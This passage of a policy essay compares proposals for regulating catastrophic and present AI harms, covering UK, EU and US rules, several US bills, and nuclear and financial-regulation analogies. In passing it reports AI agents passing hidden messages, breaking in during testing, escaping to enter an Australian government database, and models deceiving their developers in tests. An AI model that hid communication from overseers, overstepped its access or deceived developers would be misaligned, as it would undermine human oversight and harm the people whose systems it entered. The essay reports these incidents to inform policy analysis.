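Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Because that rating mixed up whether AI could cause an outcome and whether it would, participants in Study 2 separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Participants in Study 3 gave all three ratings.

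The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
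| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
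| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group in Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favours the critics. It narrowly missed significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. The 95 per cent interval in Study 3, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among Americans. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it cannot rule out such a fall in Britain.

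A survey experiment like this cannot settle what happens to budgets or laws. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly without facing the trade-offs a finance minister makes with a limited budget. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from years of lobbying and conferences, and the participants were not lawmakers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded cautiously that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

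### Which warnings make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did force people to choose. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would best persuade them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

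Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows only how messages compare with one another, so a message with the lowest score may still have had an effect. Three messages are also a small sample of what somebody could say about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health score, and without it the theme's average was neutral. People who find a message compelling in a survey may also never contact their representative.

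Campaigners wrote the study. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules against it, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because extinction does not mobilise people. They would not obviously have wanted this result, which makes it somewhat more credible.

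One strategy uses present harms to win support for rules on catastrophic ones, which reverses the usual complaint that catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. It could still disappoint the people it mobilises. A parent who signs a petition after reading about a teenager's suicide might get a law like California's SB 53, under which such deaths would not count as a catastrophe, however many there were.

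### Media coverage, money and talent

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. Warnings about extinction became much more prominent that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and several open letters. Grunewald compared Google searches before and after, and found that interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright had risen. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were close to zero.

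Funding for work on present harms had not obviously suffered either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

Grunewald thought each piece of this evidence was weak. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so a change of priorities in the spring might not have shown by the autumn. The figures cannot show whether these groups would have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction, and they do not cover where researchers chose to work. The figures are now mainly of historical interest.

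More recent search data, which Trippenbach and colleagues tracked until August 2025, suggest that extinction never got much public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the best-known open letters and the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspaper reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, led people to look it up.

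Searches measure what readers want to know, which may differ from what journalists print. Hoes and Gilardi cite earlier research on British headlines to support the view that alarmist coverage of AI often raises existential themes. But if that coverage had drawn readers' attention away from present harms, the suicides would probably not have caused such a sharp rise in searches.

### The UK institute drops bias

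Mandates are better evidence of displacement, because officials have to write down what an institution will and will not do. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

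On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the critics of the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

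Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Either bias had been a small part of the work, so little was lost, or the work did change.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports new ways to reduce discrimination. He did not say how much money or how many staff would move, or whether either programme could test frontier models as the institute does.

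This is a clear case of a government removing a present harm from an institution's remit while keeping catastrophic ones. But the government kept other present harms in the remit, including fraud, which shows that it was not concerned only with extinction. It also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office and whose subjects include AI-made images of child abuse. The remit now covers security and crime but not social harms, so it includes only some of what critics call present harms.

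### Discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice

The dispute over the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concerns the more demanding of the AI Act's two tiers, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks. Developers can follow the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, so the drafters had to decide which risks all developers in this tier must assess.

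The digital-rights group CDT (2024) complained at the end of 2024 that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. The third draft, published in March 2025, went further in that direction by moving discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press reported. Only four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

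The drafters argued that a systemic risk must come from the special abilities of the most capable models, and that other laws and other parts of the AI Act were better suited to other risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that those laws leave gaps. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the underlying models. The risk assessments in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This weakens the drafters' distinction, because discrimination increased along with ability.

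The Ada Lovelace Institute, 5Rights and other groups protested in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), and noted that legislators who had negotiated the Act objected too. The letter suggests how a focus on catastrophe can shape a law without anyone deciding to neglect other harms. According to the signatories, supporters of the draft wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that companies already used. But all except one of the frameworks cited in the draft did little about human rights or child abuse material, because companies had written them mainly for extreme risks. Building on these frameworks made the companies' voluntary priorities a template for the rules.

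The final version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. The four risks from the third draft are still the only ones that every developer must treat as systemic. But developers must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, sexual images made without consent and concentration of power. They then analyse each risk and decide which are systemic.

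Suppose a developer finds that its model gives lower ratings to job applicants who write in a certain dialect. It has to consider discrimination, which the third draft had made optional. But it could conclude that the risk is not specific to highly capable models, because weaker ones show the same bias, and stop there. It could not use this reasoning to dismiss the risk that its model helps someone build biological weapons. If the developer decides that the discrimination is a systemic risk, it has to analyse that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level, as it would for biological weapons.

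The final Code therefore gives more protection against discrimination than the third draft did, but less than it gives against the four compulsory risks. WITNESS, a human-rights group, still thought the private sector's interests had taken priority over requests for stronger rights protections.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The drafters' argument that other parts of the AI Act would deal with discrimination weakened a year later. The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, education, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

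For 16 months, the EU can fine a developer that fails to assess the risk of a biological attack but cannot enforce the Act's high-risk duties against a company selling biased hiring software. Victims of discrimination can still rely on older equality and privacy laws. This gap in enforcement looks like the displacement that critics predicted, but the timing alone does not show that concern about catastrophe delayed the high-risk duties.

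No available evidence shows that officials delayed the high-risk rules to make room for work on systemic risk. Supporters of the Omnibus gave other reasons, including simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness, as Raposo recounts in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, was disappointed that the Omnibus mostly delayed them instead of fixing them.

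The details also count against such a motive. The delay covers AI in critical infrastructure, which someone worried about catastrophe would want to regulate early. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the same amendment introduced the December 2026 ban on undressing tools and a ban on AI systems that make child abuse material. Both bans address present harms, and the EU acted on these sooner than on hiring.

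A more likely explanation is the number of companies affected. The high-risk rules apply to many businesses that sell or use AI, all of which can complain about the cost, while the systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of frontier developers. A government that wants to reduce the burden on business will tend to postpone the broader rules first, even if it never thinks about extinction. Victims of discrimination would still wait longer, but abolishing the systemic-risk rules would not help them.

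### Can work on one harm help with the other?

Attention to catastrophe and attention to present harms may instead reinforce each other. Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1 offers some support, since headlines about existential risk also made participants think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The effect was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3. The searches of August 2025 suggest that present harms, in this case suicides, can also create public interest in regulating AI generally.

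Institutions offer better evidence that work on catastrophic risks and present harms can share capacity. The UK institute's new team on crimes such as making child abuse images works alongside colleagues who study weapons and cyberattacks, and both groups need to know whether a user can get past a model's safeguards. The EU's Code requires developers to monitor their models after release and track serious incidents, which should make it easier to monitor discrimination too, once a developer accepts that discrimination is a systemic risk. In the United States, the FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly covered both safety incidents and privacy policies, so one set of investigators can pursue both.

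These examples show that sharing is possible, but nobody has measured how much it saves. Sharing probably works better for general tools, such as incident records, powers to demand documents and methods for attacking safeguards, than for specialist knowledge. A virologist who can judge whether a model helps with pathogens has no particular skill at detecting unfair hiring, and a bias auditor needs employers' records that a frontier laboratory does not have.

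The UK's AI Security Institute already had staff who knew how to test frontier models, so adding some bias tests would probably have cost little compared with building a separate team. Limited resources are therefore a weak explanation for excluding bias from its remit, which suggests that ministers made a political choice about the institute's purpose.

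## Should catastrophic AI risk have its own agency?

The UK government could change its AI institute's remit with an announcement. CAISI, the US federal office that tests frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards but does not enforce them. Only Congress can create a US regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model, and by early December 2026 its members had proposed several such regulators.

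Other parts of the government already share the work. A June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two cybersecurity offices to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. One of those offices reportedly led the drafting of the order, while the White House chief of staff was central to the wider response, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* With responsibility divided this way, a developer with an urgent problem might not know which office to contact.

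### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | What it can stop | Does it cover other AI harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A new Commerce official sets rules, private verifiers judge the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary issues emergency orders | Development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 or 90 days at a time | No |
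| FRONTIER Act, November revision | A new Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Dangerous frontier models | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models, and the Commerce Secretary decides | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Mostly no, though developers would be liable for some unintended harm to outsiders |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Release of any advanced model without approval | Mostly no |
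| Sanders-Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Advanced development until rules exist, unapproved releases, and superintelligence altogether | Mostly no |
| Cantwell framework | NIST sets standards, and independent auditors check them | Release of a model that has not passed its audit | Yes |
| Senate select committee | Senators | Nothing directly | Yes |

### Private verifiers or government testers

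The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that assess the largest developers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. The main rules would be due within 180 days, but the text authorises no money for the office. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and gave the work to CAISI.

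To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test safeguards and keep its methods up to date. It would lose the licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out.

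That exception gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults, and perhaps to list every conceivable fault, since they are protected if they have filed a warning. But developers hire the verifiers and may prefer lenient ones. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers remain independent.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. According to the U.S. House summary of the bill, the company could challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, and disobeying it could cost $10 million per violation per day.

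The bill's emergency power would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because nothing suggested that they were about to cause a catastrophe as the bill defines it. An employee who noticed them could have sent a confidential report to the Under Secretary. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the July text dropped the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so the employee might have been fired for reporting them.

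Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still has no binding federal safety standards, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, had not formally joined it by 4 December.

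A coalition wrote to Senate leaders in September, objecting mainly to the lack of federal standards. The letter, published by ARI (2026), asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards. Under the July bill, each company would still choose its own risk thresholds.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what the coalition wants. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November and a draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, proposes civil penalties, emergency powers and a federal minimum that states could exceed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models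 improve and require human oversight of AI research.

Government evaluators inside OpenAI might have understood the agents' hidden messages sooner than the company did. But the government would have to recruit them, and CAISI lost two prominent people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, around the time the FRONTIER Act appeared. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

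Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Because the break-ins happened during testing, requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented them.

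### A new department or an existing one

The Sanders-Casar bill would create a whole department for AI. Developers would have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get final approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people or modifying themselves. Existing models have deceived their developers in tests, so this ban too might cover products already on sale.

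The department would have the widest powers of any of these proposals and would probably take the longest to build. The development pause would limit the risk in the meantime, but if the department was slow to hire staff and write rules, the pause would hold up every advanced model, including those that turned out to be safe.

Senator Maria Cantwell would build on NIST instead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework in which NIST experts would write enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, and covered models would need an independent audit before release. The framework also includes protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential decisions made with AI. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would also put a Center for AI Security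 and Innovation inside NIST.

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, sees a difficulty with relying on NIST because it builds consensus standards and is not a regulator (*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, 2026). Companies help it because it doesn't punish them, and they may become less candid if it starts to. Congress could avoid this by letting NIST write the standards and another body enforce them. Baird wants a commission of politicians, former officials, companies and independent experts to report on such questions within six months.

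Emergency powers could also go to a department that already handles emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office.

Any of these bills would also need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this requirement to favour light rules.

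### A Senate committee for AI

Several Democratic senators also want a new Senate committee on AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, gives the most detailed proposal. His committee would have subpoena power, recommend legislation, and examine jobs, children, privacy, civil rights and elections as well as national security. In a letter of 19 November, published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper suggested a committee that would "complement" the existing ones. Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

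Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objects that existing committees should keep the work. His committee would lose influence, but his objection has merit. If the new committee could only recommend laws, it would add a step, because its bills would still have to go through the old committees. Senators who oversee hospitals, banks or the armed forces also know how those institutions work.

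The Senate dealt with this problem in 1976, when it created its Select Committee on Intelligence, gave it power over legislation, and reserved seats for members of four existing committees, including Armed Services and Judiciary. An AI committee built the same way could handle secret test results while keeping ties to the rest of the Senate. But it could not replace a regulator, because it would have no power to stop a model.

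### What a specialist would gain and lose

Very few people can judge whether a frontier model would help someone make a pathogen, and most of them could earn far more at an AI company. Spreading them across ten agencies might leave each with one or two. This scarcity is a strong argument for a central testing team but a weaker one for a separate regulator, because the team could serve the FTC, the Homeland Security Department and state attorneys general without enforcement powers of its own.

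The need for secrecy is another reason to have a specialist agency. A report explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards is itself dangerous, so its readers need secure systems and security clearances that many general regulators lack. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to notice. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June began as a confidential letter, and other agencies did not review it.

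The same episode weakens the argument that a separate agency is needed to act quickly. An existing department acted within a day, and Congress could add a fairer procedure without creating an agency.

A clear mandate may be the best reason for a specialist agency. People who lose money to fraud complain to regulators and their representatives, but nobody can complain about a pandemic that hasn't happened, so an agency responsible for both will face constant pressure to move staff from preventing pandemics to fighting fraud. An agency responsible only for catastrophes won't face that pressure, and its head cannot blame a failure on other duties.

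The same narrowness makes a regulator more likely to be captured, or to end up serving the companies it oversees. A frontier regulator would deal with perhaps five to ten companies, any of which might later hire its staff. It would also rely on them for information about models that nobody else had seen. A general regulator such as the FTC deals with thousands of companies and depends less on any one of them.

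Separate agencies can also leave gaps or repeat each other's work. If a chatbot contributed to many suicides, a catastrophe agency could decline to act because it considered each death in isolation too small in scale, and a health regulator could decline because it did not understand the model. If an agent stole customers' data, the catastrophe agency, the FTC and several states might all demand the same records. A specialist agency also knows less about the settings in which models are used. Its testers may know exactly how often a model makes mistakes, but a hospital regulator is more likely to know whether a tired nurse would notice them.

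### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already created a separate agency for a technology that could cause disasters. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems it had accepted would work.

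The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory duties to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and promotion to another agency. Supporters of nuclear power also favoured the split, partly because the oil crisis had made them want an agency focused on developing energy.

Separation did not end the problem. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the new regulator retained traces of the old promotional attitude and had concentrated on sudden ruptures of large pipes while neglecting smaller failures. The accident began with a smaller failure, a relief valve that stuck open. The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, in 1977, and operators there had made a mistake similar to the one made at Three Mile Island. The regulator existed to prevent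 disasters, but it overlooked this near miss because it did not resemble the kind of disaster it expected, and nobody effectively warned the Three Mile Island operators.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now usually criticized for being too cautious. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that accused it of protecting Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks, and told it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

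The 1974 reform, which separated nuclear safety from promotion, is mainly an argument against making the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety. That department exists to help American business, and three of the bills would also make it responsible for stopping American companies' most valuable products. The reform gives less support to an agency that deals only with catastrophes, because Congress made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for everyday harms as well as disasters. The commission limits the routine radiation that workers receive and regulates radioactive materials in hospitals.

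The nuclear comparison fails on expertise and the pace of change. The new nuclear regulator inherited its staff from the old commission, whereas most experts on frontier models work for the developers. A reactor also stays in one place and runs for decades on a design that inspectors can study. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, before a licensing process as slow as the nuclear one could approve it. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators might usefully be rotated, as nuclear inspectors are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant but moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

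### Stricter supervision for the largest financial firms

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress supplemented a system of general regulators with a special tier for the most dangerous firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of every bank group with at least $50 billion in assets. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose ten voting members include the heads of the main financial regulators. The council could place a nonbank company, such as an insurer, under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure could threaten the whole financial system. This required two-thirds of the council's votes, including the Treasury Secretary's.

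The council designated four such companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital sold businesses, cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing, so the council released it in 2016. This looks like a success because the company became less dangerous, although its parent also had commercial reasons to shrink it.

MetLife sued instead, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble and had refused to consider what the designation would cost. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company under this kind of designation. In March 2020, money-market funds and the market for government bonds came under severe strain, and the Federal Reserve had to rescue both with emergency lending and purchases. Designating a few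 large companies had not dealt with the risks that many smaller investors created together.

The size threshold for banks failed in another way. In 2018 Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, but let the Federal Reserve apply some stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. In a review, the Federal Reserve blamed both weaker rules and slow supervision. Supervisors had issued 31 warnings that the bank had not resolved, about three times the average for similar banks, but had not forced it to fix the problems in time.

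A frontier AI regulator could face the same difficulties. If it suspended a model and the company sued, a judge might ask for the probability of a catastrophe, and the best available estimates differ enormously. The thresholds in the July text of the FRONTIER Act can only rise, as the banks' threshold did in 2018. Even with the right thresholds, a regulator will fail if it hesitates to act on its own warnings.

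Dodd-Frank also gave everyday harm its own agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It moved consumer-protection powers there from seven other agencies because bank regulators had often put the health of banks ahead of the treatment of customers. Abusive mortgages had harmed individual borrowers and then helped cause the financial crisis. The bureau's director has a vote on the stability council, so an official who hears about harm to consumers also helps decide how to handle risks to the whole financial system. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI by putting a frontier regulator, the FTC and regulators of health and employment on one council.

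The crisis is also a warning against letting companies choose their overseers. Before 2008, a lender could pick its federal regulator by changing its type of charter, and the regulators depended on fees from the firms they supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that office. AI developers that choose and pay their own verifiers could similarly pick lenient ones. Having the government assign the verifiers would prevent this.

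Finance is an imperfect guide to AI because accountants can measure a bank's assets every quarter, while nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is. Governments can also stop a bank run by guaranteeing deposits, but they have no equivalent way to reverse the release of a pathogen.

### When precaution costs lives

An agency that focuses only on preventing disasters may ignore the harm its own precautions cause. Nuclear power provides the best evidence. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1974. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. By the time Japan created an independent regulator in 2012, almost all its reactors had stopped. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels,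 and electricity became more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died as a result. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and by much less in others. The researchers used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used when prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600. For comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima.

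The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the accident, including the government's campaigns to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) found that these campaigns increased deaths, especially on very hot days, and that motives other than price explained most of the fall in consumption. This casts some doubt on price as the main cause but supports the broader conclusion that the power shortage killed people. Neither study measures how many deaths the shutdown may have prevented by avoiding another accident.

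In Germany, the harm came from air pollution. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data and machine learning to predict how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. It then modeled how the extra pollution spread and estimated that it caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Those deaths made up most of the estimated total cost of about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

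These deaths are estimates based on research into how pollution affects mortality. The comparison also assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors, although the phase-out was part of a political programme that promoted both. But the conclusion holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions about nuclear accidents. If a severe accident would kill 10,000 people, closing the reactors would have saved lives overall only if the yearly chance of such an accident at those reactors was above 11 per cent.

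The same arithmetic is more favorable to precautions against an AI catastrophe, because the possible death toll is much higher. AI rules that caused 1,100 deaths a year by delaying useful products would still save lives on balance if they cut the yearly chance of a disaster killing a million people by more than 0.11 percentage points. Nobody knows whether any of the proposed agencies could achieve that.

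The nuclear studies also concern decisions to shut down plants, not the agencies that regulated them. Germany's government and parliament made that decision themselves. When a reactor closes, another power station has to replace its output within seconds, often by burning coal, whereas customers of a suspended AI model may be able to use a safer predecessor. They could also switch to something worse, such as a foreign model with weaker safeguards.

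The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this problem, because its verifiers have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and its emergency orders expire. But the verifiers' licences depend on whether they miss risks, not on whether they delay benefits. A health or energy regulator on the same council would have more reason to point out the benefits lost during a suspension.

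## Does AGI need its own international body?

A US agency could suspend a model developed in San Francisco but not one developed in Hangzhou, and either model might help someone start a pandemic that reaches both cities. This is the basic argument for an international body. The argument is weaker for harms that a country can protect its people from regardless of what other countries do.

### When the least careful country sets the level of safety

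A public good is something that everyone can benefit from at once and that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as protection from pandemics. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions combine differently for different public goods. He imagined an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. A flood enters at the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines everyone's protection, and raising any other stretch achieves nothing. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good.

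Protection against AI misuse depends on the country with the weakest rules, because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose five countries each have a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Four make their developers block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and the fifth requires only 10 per cent. An attacker with access to all five models will use the fifth country's, so the strict rules elsewhere give little protection. Open-weight models make this worse, since an attacker anywhere can download one.

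The risk of an accident instead adds up across countries. Suppose each of the five countries has an independent 1 per cent chance every year of catastrophically losing control of a model. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 4.9 per cent. If four of the countries cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to about 1.4 per cent even if the fifth does nothing. National rules can therefore greatly reduce the risk from loss of control, especially while a few countries build nearly all of the most capable models. But the four countries cannot get the total below 1 per cent unless the fifth also reduces its risk.

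The fifth country may have a good reason to keep its rules lax. Suppose that each year they earn it $5 billion but add $10 billion to the world's expected losses, of which it would bear $1 billion. It gains $4 billion on net, while everyone else loses $9 billion. The others would gain by paying it $6 billion a year to tighten its rules, but they would need an agreement and a way to check that it had done so.

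### Harms that stay at home and harms that travel

A biased lending tool mostly harms borrowers in the country where the lender operates. A country that bans the tool protects its own borrowers even if every other country allows it, so an international body would add little.

Fraud and disinformation complicate this contrast because they cross borders too. A scammer abroad can clone a voice and call a pensioner in Ohio, and the American police may never reach him. But the United States can make banks hold suspicious payments and phone companies block faked numbers. If those measures stop 90 per cent of the frauds, Americans lose far less money. Stopping nine engineered pandemics out of ten would still leave one, which might kill millions. The case for an international body therefore depends less on whether a harm crosses borders than on whether a country can defend itself at home and could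 tolerate the cases its defences miss.

Governments already cooperate on cross-border fraud without an institution for AI. The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime helps police in one member country get electronic evidence from another.

An escaped AI agent is harder for the affected country to deal with. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can strengthen its databases, but it has no inspectors in the American data centres where such agents run.

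### The Security Council session of September 2026

The prime minister spoke on 23 September, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France convened the meeting, and four outside speakers briefed the members.

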